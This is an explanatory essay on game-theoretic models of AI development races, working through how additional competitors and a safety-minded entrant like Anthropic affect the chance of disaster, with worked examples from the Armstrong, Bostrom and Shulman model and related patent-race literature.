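# How extra competitors and a safety-minded entrant change AI risk in formal race models

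## The question and the parts of a race model

A race model of AI development uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. Several developers compete to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each can take precautions that make its own system less likely to cause a disaster, but these precautions take time. Solving the model means working out how careful each developer will choose to be and how likely a disaster then is.

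Most of this work asks how competition in general affects safety. A narrower question is what happens when a cautious entrant, a new competitor that gives safety more weight than the incumbents do, joins a race already under way. The usual example is Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leadership did not take AI safety seriously enough. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and closed its first day of trading at a value of about $1.76 trillion. That day, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to autonomously build more powerful AI. Some of the company's former allies now think its existence makes a catastrophe more likely.

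### Players, choices, payoffs and information

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to them, a payoff for each player in each outcome, and a rule for what each player knows when choosing. In a race model, the players are the competitors, called teams in some models and firms or labs in others. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting whatever that player cares about, not just money.

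*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a full example of a race model. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety, meaning something like the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the main version, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. A variant delays this information, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, so the modeller's choice about information can change the result on its own.

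A much smaller game shows how the problem arises. Two labs each choose to be careful or to hurry. Winning is worth 10 and losing 0. A disaster wipes out the prize and gives both labs −10, whoever caused it. Only a hurried lab's system can cause a disaster, and it does so one time in five. A hurried lab always beats a careful one, and labs that move at the same pace each win half the time. The table gives the average payoffs, with lab A's first.

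| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| Lab A hurries | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful too and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 by hurrying. If B hurries, a careful A has no chance at the prize but still bears a 20 percent risk of disaster, for a payoff of −2, while a hurried A gets 2. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and so does B. Both hurrying is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. Both labs would prefer the 5 they each get when both are careful, but either could then gain by hurrying. They end up with an avoidable 20 percent chance of disaster even though neither has misjudged the danger.

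*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how the same trap would work among real companies. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. This lowers its rivals' expected ranking, so they cut too. In the worst case, this race to the bottom continues until winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race in this way is that regulation, liability and customers penalize them for safety failures.

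Caring more about disaster isn't enough to get a lab out of the trap. Suppose A counts a disaster as a loss of 50 instead of 10, which is what being cautious means in this small game. If B hurries, the risk of disaster is one in five whatever A does, so the extra weight lowers A's expected payoff equally for both choices. A expects −10 from being careful and −6 from hurrying, so it hurries.

If the chance that a hurried system causes disaster rises from 20 to 30 percent, and A's loss is put back at 10, hurrying against a careful rival yields 4, less than the 5 from being careful, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual hurry is still an equilibrium too, because it gives each lab 0.5, while a lab that turns careful alone gets −3. Which of the two comes about depends on what each lab expects of the other. Under Askell and colleagues' condition, a lab should be careful here only if it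 puts the chance of its rival being careful above about 78 percent. They identify five factors that favour cooperation: trust, a large shared gain from mutual care, a small loss from being careful when the rival is not, little to gain from hurrying when the rival is careful, and a bad enough outcome when everyone hurries.

Labs that do not trust each other might try commitment, which means making a promise about their own conduct that rivals believe and that they cannot break without losing much. In the 30 percent game, one lab's commitment to care is enough, because the rival's best reply is to be careful too. In the 20 percent game, it backfires because the rival hurries and collects 6, while the committed lab gets −2 and the risk of disaster stays the same. Askell and colleagues quote a real promise of this general kind. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close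 to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Whether that was a commitment in this sense depends on whether rivals believed it and how much OpenAI would have lost by breaking it.

### The patent-race ancestry

Economists built models like these for patents decades before anyone applied them to AI. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) related the number of competing firms to the pace of research. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level and make research too fast.

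In Loury's model, and in part of Dasgupta and Stiglitz's work, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of a discovery, so no firm can be ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets experience improve that chance. If two firms cannot both make money and the follower has no way to overtake, an arbitrarily small head start makes the follower give up at once, even though it might still have won by luck. Competition returns when the follower can leapfrog the leader, for instance by finishing an early stage of the research first or by catching up before the leader notices. The paper also shows that if firms could commit to continuing no matter what, the firm with less experience could drive out the leader.

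Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, likewise found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added uncertainty about technical progress, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower and effort rose as the gap closed. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same pattern in a two-stage race. Both firms speed up when the follower draws level, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower has more to win. These results suggest that a new competitor may change nothing if it is hopelessly behind, but makes every competitor work harder if it draws level.

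In a patent race, the harm from racing is wasted money. The AI models add the risk of a disaster that hurts every player, including those who lose the race and those who are careful. Fudenberg and Koh say this shared risk distinguishes their model from older race models. It gives each lab a stake in how its rivals behave, which can give it a reason to hold back or to try to finish before a careless rival.

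AI race models inherit from the patent literature a finish line and a large prize for coming first, but AI development may have neither. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but concede that latecomers often do better because they can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes. They also allow that AI development could be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, with no finish line.

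### The case for a safety-minded lab, and the case against

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its AI model Claude should think and behave, calls the company's existence "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a research argument. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers limited to small ones cannot study what matters. Defenders also argue that a lab at the frontier will have money, expertise and influence when the important decisions are made, while people who stayed out may have none of these. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "a race to the top on safety",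 in which AI companies compete on safety.

Critics reply that every new lab adds speed and pressure, whatever its founders intend. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, writing that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. A sympathetic commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* described the main disagreement as "how likely is this to accelerate race dynamics and how bad is that?" Harsher critics argue that a safety-first company that competes on capabilities does more harm by shortening the time left than its later good work can make up for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

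People disagree about whether the race is inevitable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down far too quickly. She lists valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy and human cloning. She also reports the standard objection, from the writer Scott Alexander, that discouraging AI work mostly discourages the most careful companies, "and the reckless ones will get there first". If Grace is right, Anthropic's wager relies too heavily on the assumption that powerful AI is coming "regardless".

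The small game can support either camp, because a careful entrant's effect on risk depends on what the incumbents were doing before it arrived. In the version where hurrying carries a 30 percent risk, two labs are both careful and get 5 each. Suppose a third lab enters that is always careful. Three careful labs would each win a third of the time, which is worth 3.3, while an incumbent that hurries still expects 4. Mutual care is no longer an equilibrium, so both incumbents hurry, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 30 percent even though the entrant itself is careful. In the 20 percent version, the incumbents were already hurrying. If the same careful lab enters with a one-in-ten chance of beating them, they keep hurrying, and the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent.

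### Four channels and three kinds of entry

A cautious entrant can change the risk in four ways.

- It can win in place of a riskier team. With everyone else's conduct held fixed, the gain is the entrant's chance of winning times the difference between its disaster risk and that of the team it displaces: in the example just given, 0.1 × 20, or two percentage points.
- It can change how rivals behave. They may hurry because the prize is now harder to win, or take more care because customers and staff begin to expect it.
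- It can produce safety knowledge. How far this helps depends on whether rivals can use the results and choose to. In 2023 Anthropic said that it published safety research but generally kept its capabilities research to itself, which is the policy one would want if this channel is to do good without feeding the race.
- It can make agreement easier or harder. An extra lab is one more party to persuade and to monitor, but it may also be the party that proposes a deal.

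Anthropic illustrates both sides of that last point. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. But Anthropic holds that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that it will not slow down alone.

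These effects can work in opposite directions, so their sizes matter. Grace complains that people thinking about AI risk often treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong, and both camps are prone to this here.

The source of the entrant's people and money also matters. A split from an incumbent, as when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, at first adds a competitor without adding much to the industry's total resources. It may also leave the incumbent less cautious, since the people who left were the cautious ones. An entrant with new resources brings in capital and staff that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, which raises total effort. Over time, a split can come to resemble this second kind of entry. Anthropic began with a handful of people from OpenAI, and by October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it had raised $141 billion. A public project, meaning one run by one or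 more governments, need not make a profit, and its sponsors can write rules for everyone else. It could also turn a commercial race into one between states.

### What each sort of evidence can show

Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not which assumptions describe the AI industry. A single worked case can disprove a general claim, as the three-lab example does for the claim that a perfectly careful entrant can never raise risk.

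Researchers use simulation when algebra can't settle a question about a model. Grossman and Shapiro could not prove whether a firm that pulls ahead will speed up or slow down, because either can happen, so they computed the race for a wide range of costs, prizes and interest rates. Most often the leader sped up and the follower slowed down. Such a result shows what is typical across the values tested, so its usefulness depends on how well those values were chosen.

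Players may well not behave as the equilibrium predicts, and experiments test whether they do. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and effort mostly did not respond to the gap as the theory predicts. The stakes in a laboratory are also very different from those in the industry.

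Observers can study real labs with real stakes, but they see only one history, so they can't compare the years since 2021 with the same years without Anthropic. No disaster of the kind the models describe has occurred yet, so observers have to infer the risk from what they can record, such as speed, spending and published safety policies.

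## The racing-to-the-precipice model

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The race has a single round in which all teams simultaneously choose how careful to be, and the winner's choice determines the chance of a disaster.

### The rules of the race

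In the model, n teams race to build an AI. Each team has a capability c, meaning how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the winner chose s = 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30 percent, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

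A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and gives the example of a firm with e = 0.4, which regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity needn't involve ill will, since a firm that expects the winner to take the whole market has high enmity even towards a rival it admires.

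Each team draws its capability independently and uniformly from the range 0 to µ. Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point, so a larger µ makes capability matter more relative to skipping precautions. At µ = 1, a team with maximum capability and full precautions only ties with a team that has zero capability and takes no precautions. At µ = 5, a team with maximum capability and full precautions beats any team with capability below 4, whatever precautions that team skips.

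Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. With no information, teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

### How careful the teams are

With no information, nothing distinguishes one team from another when they choose. They all pick the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This lets it overtake a rival that would have beaten it by less than ε, which adds ε/µ to its chance of winning. A win is worth s and a loss (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win gains es. The total gain is ε × es/µ. Against this, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now less safe by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium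 the gain and the cost are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If this is greater than 1, teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI researchers were close to the no-information case, because those researchers knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

With private information, a team of capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals have less, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Cutting safety by ε again buys some extra wins. It now beats rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The reach is longer than ε because an abler rival spends part of its advantage on precautions. The extra chance of winning is therefore ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/((1 − s′)µⁿ⁻¹), and each extra win is again worth es. The cost is ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to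 cost and cancelling leaves

es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

If safety is a fixed multiple of capability, s = kx, this becomes ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, and so

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Able teams are careful and weak teams gamble. With two teams and e = 1, a team of capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team of capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

With public information, the outcome depends on the two most capable teams and the gap Δ between them. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. To win, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its payoff is then almost exactly s − Δ. Winning is the better option if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

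s = Δ/e

and no more, up to the ceiling of 1. Any extra care would tempt the second team to overtake.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's limit is a safety level of 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing and about 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 by winning, so it would try to win. At 0.4 it gets 0.2 either way and has no reason to try. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which extends the model to races with an element of luck, also gives the second team's safety level, which is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.2 here. The second team is more reckless than the leader, but it never causes a disaster directly because it loses. The 60 percent risk comes from the leader, which has cut its precautions to deter the second team from trying to win.

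In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions, so cutting corners adds danger without changing the winner. With two teams, no information, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Both teams end up worse off than if they had been careful, as in the previous section's two-lab game, but here they choose a level of precaution on a sliding scale instead of choosing between care and hurry.

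### The chance of disaster

The risk is 1 minus the winner's safety, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn. Each case has two formulas. The formula for lower µ applies when the winner falls short of full safety in every draw, except possibly the most favourable one. The formula for higher µ accounts for draws in which the winner reaches full safety.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk at lower µ | Risk at higher µ |
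|---|---|---|---|
| No information | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0, if µ ≥ en |
| Private information | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| Public information | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ e |

Here are the risks for two and five teams at three settings.

| Setting | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
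|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

The model shows the direction in which each quantity moves the risk, but these percentages aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, and the risk can be anything from zero to near certainty depending on their values. A higher µ always lowers the risk, unless the risk is already zero, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues see little chance of changing µ, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward.

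Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams and looks easier to change. With public information and µ = 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects. Bova and colleagues study a contract that would also lower it, a "windfall clause" in which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 1 and both pledge half their winnings to causes they value as highly as their own profit. The loser then gets half as much from a success as the winner, so enmity falls to 0.5 and the public-information risk at µ = 1 drops from 67 to 42 percent. If the firms value the causes only half as highly as profit, enmity falls only to about 0.67 and the risk to 52 percent. In Bova and colleagues' version, the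 pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm that signs can't be the only one giving its profits away.

### What an extra team does

A lone team would take full precautions, since it has nobody to beat. With public information, e = 1 and µ = 1, adding a second team raises the risk from zero to 67 percent, and a third raises it to 75 percent. Going from five teams to six raises it only from 83 to 86 percent. In this model, a new competitor therefore adds the most risk when few teams are already racing. For the same reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and a merger helps most when few teams are left.

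When information is public, extra teams raise the risk only because they make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly between 0 and µ. The capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of µ/(n + 1). The gap between the top two teams is one of those pieces, so at µ = 1 it averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

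This also means that many entrants don't change the risk. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6 and the second team 0.4, with e = 1. The gap is 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent. An entrant at 0.3 changes neither. An entrant at 0.55 cuts the gap to 0.05 and raises the risk to 95 percent. An entrant at 0.9 takes the lead with a gap of 0.3, and the risk falls to 70 percent. Entry narrows the gap on average, but a single entrant can narrow it, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how its capability compares with that of the top two teams. Followers in the patent-race models likewise mattered mainly when they were close to the leader.

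When capabilities are private, even an entrant with almost no ability can lead its rivals to cut safety, because they can't tell that it is weak. With e = 1, the formula for private information reduces to s = x/n, so when a third team joins two others, each incumbent cuts its safety by a third (unless it was at the ceiling).

A smaller gap may not be more dangerous in every kind of race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, which fits the 2013 result. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high. A bitter enemy may gamble because it is far behind.

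### When five teams are safer than two

The bottom rows of the table are an exception to the rule that more teams increase the risk. With private information, e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when information is private, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

Extra teams also intensify competition, which pushes risk up by making each team more likely to cut corners. With two teams, a team takes risks if its capability is below 1.5. With five, that threshold rises to 3. But the winner is below the threshold only if *every* team is, and the chance of that is (1.5/5)², or 9 percent, for two teams and (3/5)⁵, or about 8 percent, for five. Most of the benefit of extra teams comes from the winner taking smaller risks, because when all the teams are below the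 threshold, the best of five is usually closer to it than the best of two. Its average chance of causing a disaster is then one in six, against one in three for the best of two. The overall chance of disaster is therefore 3.0 percent with two teams (9 percent times a third) and 1.3 percent with five (7.8 percent times a sixth).

Adding teams helps only up to a point. At these settings the formula gives the lowest risk, 1.25 percent, with four teams. The risk rises to 4.8 percent with eight, which is worse than with two, and to 17 percent with ten. The exception also requires a high µ. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when µ exceeds about 3.8. By then the two-team risk has already fallen to about 5 percent, so the exception applies to races that were already fairly safe.

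The benefit of dividing teams also disappears when teams know each other's capabilities. At the same settings but with public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 9.7 to 22 percent. Armstrong and colleagues say that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and if the divided teams somehow did not remember each other's capabilities. A lab founded by people who have just left a competitor, as Anthropic was, can hardly meet that condition at the start.

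### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

The formulas support only part of the claim in the 2013 report's abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. The risk is always lowest when teams have no information. But knowing everyone's capability is not always more dangerous than knowing only one's own, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the report. In the table, for two teams at e = 0.5, public information is safer at µ = 1 (42 against 56 percent) and more dangerous at µ = 5 (9.7 against 3.0 percent).

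At µ = 1, teams that know each other's capabilities sometimes find that the leader is ahead by 0.5 or more, which is enough for it to take full precautions. With two teams, this happens a quarter of the time. A leader that knows only its own capability never takes full precautions at this setting. As µ grows, private information becomes safer than public information. A private-information race is then dangerous only if all n teams are weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. A public-information race is dangerous whenever the second team is close to the first, which becomes less likely only in proportion to 1/µ.

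Emery-Xu and colleagues tested the information result by dropping the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, which could be AI or a biological weapon, and a state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. At m = 0, both competitors are equally likely to win. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 99 percent of the time at m = 50. As m approaches infinity, luck no longer affects the outcome and the model reduces to the 2013 version.

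Decisive races are generally more dangerous. When slightly more speed hardly changes who wins, competitors have little reason to sacrifice safety for it. With no information or private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness, m, unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, risk rises steeply, then falls slightly beyond m = 20.

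They also confirm that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners will help it or only endanger a race it would have won anyway. Whether public or private information is more dangerous depends on m. For an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is more dangerous when m is above 6, and private information is more dangerous below that. As m falls, luck matters more, and rivals who can see that they are nearly level have less reason to cut corners because a small cut in safety no longer decides the race. States that can't see each other adjust more slowly, and a state that believes it is weak keeps taking risks. At these values the 2013 formulas give 49.5 percent for both public and private information, so the extra danger of public information must fade again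 when m becomes very large.

So the 2013 claim needs a qualification. Telling competitors where they stand raises the risk if they turn out to be close and a small lead settles the race. It can lower the risk if they are far apart or if luck matters much. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in new fields and early research, and high decisiveness when a project nears its end or builds on an existing technology. AI firms that improve their models mainly by scaling up known methods seem closer to the high end, though nobody has estimated the decisiveness parameter m for them.

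Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with history. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. They treat this as a case of private information, in which a state raced hard because it wrongly thought it was behind. After the launch of Sputnik, by contrast, both sides knew they were close, and the space race followed. Their example for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results openly. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret.

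These cases illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match the predictions, and the missile case measures how many weapons a country built rather than how many precautions it skipped. Their model also has only two states, so it can't test the 2013 report's claims about the number of teams.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman list several possible refinements to their model: less precise knowledge of capabilities, enmity that differs between teams, uncertainty about how safe a project is, and a process that unfolds over time. When they published the model in *AI and Society* (2016), they said its practical lessons depended on whether the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

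The most serious omission is probably time. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions in response to the others, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to anything. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that questions about watching rivals and coordinating with them can't arise in a static race. The omission also matters for the information result, because in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's other model, delayed news of a rival's progress makes restraint harder. The 2013 model also can't capture the complaint that new labs shorten the time left to prepare, because somebody always builds the AI and the date has no effect on the risk.

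In this model, disaster can come only from the winner, and only once. Real developers test and release many systems along the way, and a losing team's system could do harm before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count for part of the overall safety. States then choose less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If winner and loser count equally and enmity is 0.9, the safety that states choose with no information falls to 55 percent of its earlier level, provided that level was below the ceiling. A model in which losers are harmless may therefore understate how much an extra competitor adds to the risk.

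Bova and colleagues note that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for everyone, though it need not mean extinction. An accident that led governments to ban the technology would count, since every developer would lose the prize. But the model has no customers, courts or regulators to punish a careless team before a disaster, whereas drug companies face all three.

The model fixes the number of teams and lets none of them stay out, so it does not represent entry itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep that assumption. The closest the model comes to adding a competitor is comparing a race of n teams with a race of n + 1. This comparison assumes that each extra team makes a fresh draw from the same range of capabilities and takes nothing from the others. That describes a newcomer with its own money and staff better than a group that splits off from an incumbent and weakens it.

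Precautions lower every team's score by the same amount, one point for full safety, so no team can discover a way to be safe that lowers its score less, or pass one on to its rivals. Every team also has the same enmity and receives a payoff of zero in a disaster. Teams in the 2013 model differ in capability, and as a result in how careful they choose to be, but none cares more about safety than the others.

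## A cautious team placed inside the racing-to-the-precipice model

Armstrong and colleagues' model could represent a cautious entrant as a team that keeps its safety level s at 1 whatever its rivals do, or as one whose enmity e differs from theirs.

The worked cases below are new calculations, not results from the 2013 report. They use its public-information rules, under which the team with the highest score (c − s) wins and ties go to the more capable team.

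### An entrant that never cuts its precautions

In the earlier example, the two incumbents have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. The leader's score is 0.4, the same as the second team's score with no precautions. An ordinary entrant with a capability of 0.5 forces the leader to cut its safety to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90 percent.

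Now suppose the entrant at 0.5 is rigid, meaning that it always takes full precautions. Its score is −0.5, so neither incumbent has to react, and the risk stays at 80 percent. The same is true of a rigid entrant anywhere behind the leader, because it isn't really competing. But the incumbents have to believe that it will keep its precautions. If they expect it to drop them once it falls behind, the leader must treat it as an ordinary entrant, and the risk is 90 percent again.

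A modest lead in capability doesn't let a rigid entrant reduce the risk. An entrant with a capability of 0.9 is 0.3 ahead of the best incumbent, but full precautions lower its score by 1, to −0.1. The best incumbent overtakes it without changing its behavior, and the risk is still 80 percent.

A larger lead can increase the risk. With a capability of 1.5, the rigid entrant is 0.9 ahead and scores 0.5, so the best incumbent would lose with its previous score of 0.4. At an enmity of 1, the incumbent places no value on a rival's success, so it cuts its safety to just under 0.1 and wins. The risk is then 90 percent, higher than if the entrant, the most capable and most careful team, had stayed out. For leads between 0.8 and 1, the risk equals the lead, so a lead of 0.99 produces a 99 percent risk. At a lead of 1, the risk drops to zero because even an incumbent that takes no precautions can no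 longer win.

To win, a rigid entrant needs a lead at least as large as its rivals' enmity, so lower enmity makes rigidity easier to sustain. At e = 0.5, an incumbent gets 0.5 if a fully safe rival wins. To overtake a rigid entrant that is 0.7 ahead, the incumbent would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning that way is worth less to it than losing. The entrant therefore wins with no risk.

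### An entrant that bends

A flexible entrant takes as much care as it can while still winning. If it is 0.9 ahead and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.9. Its score is then 0.6, which the best incumbent can equal only by taking no precautions. The entrant wins by giving up a tenth of its precautions, and the risk is 10 percent, compared with 90 percent when the entrant is rigid.

With a lead of 0.3, the flexible entrant can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk is 70 percent. With a lead of 0.1, the risk is 90 percent, which is worse than if it had never entered, because its lead is smaller than the previous leader's 0.2 lead. An ordinary team with the same capability would produce the same results, because any leader in this model already takes as much care as it can without losing. The flexible entrant's good intentions therefore don't reduce the risk any further.

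So bending lowers the risk only if the entrant leads by more than the old gap of 0.2 and less than a full point. It raises the risk if the entrant is within 0.2 of the best incumbent, ahead or behind. This bears on a change Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's case for the version released on February 24, 2026, which is that if it slowed down while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026), Anthropic no longer commits to delaying potentially dangerous work on its own if it believes it lacks a significant lead. Semafor's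 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's view that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The model supports this reasoning only for a developer that is well ahead and would lose to someone less careful if it refused to compromise on safety. For a developer that is only slightly ahead or already behind, refusing to compromise leaves the risk at 80 percent, while compromising can raise it to 90 percent or more.

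### Two opposite meanings of "safety-minded"

Suppose instead that each follower has its own enmity, e. A follower that trails by Δ still overtakes if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. To keep all of them from overtaking, the leader has to keep its safety no higher than the smallest Δ/e among its followers.

In the base case, the second team limits the leader's precautions to 0.2. An entrant 0.1 behind the leader lowers this limit to 0.1 if its enmity is 1. If its enmity is 0.5, the limit it imposes is also 0.2, so the risk doesn't change. If its enmity is zero, it never wants to overtake, however close it is. The leader has to cut its precautions equally far whatever its own enmity, because the followers' temptation to overtake forces the cut.

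Whether a safety-minded team has high or low enmity depends on what it is worried about. Suppose it values winning at W, a rival's success at L and a disaster at −D. Converting these to the model's scale, where winning is worth 1 and disaster 0, gives

e = (W − L)/(W + D).

In the first section's two-lab game, winning was worth 10, losing 0 and a disaster −10, so enmity was 0.5. A lab that values a disaster at −50 has an enmity of 0.17. If it also values a rival's success at −40, because it believes the rival would put a working AI to terrible use, its enmity rises to 0.83. When this lab is 0.1 behind the leader in the base case, it adds no pressure with an enmity of 0.17, but with 0.83 it forces the leader down to a safety level of 0.12, which means an 88 percent risk of disaster.

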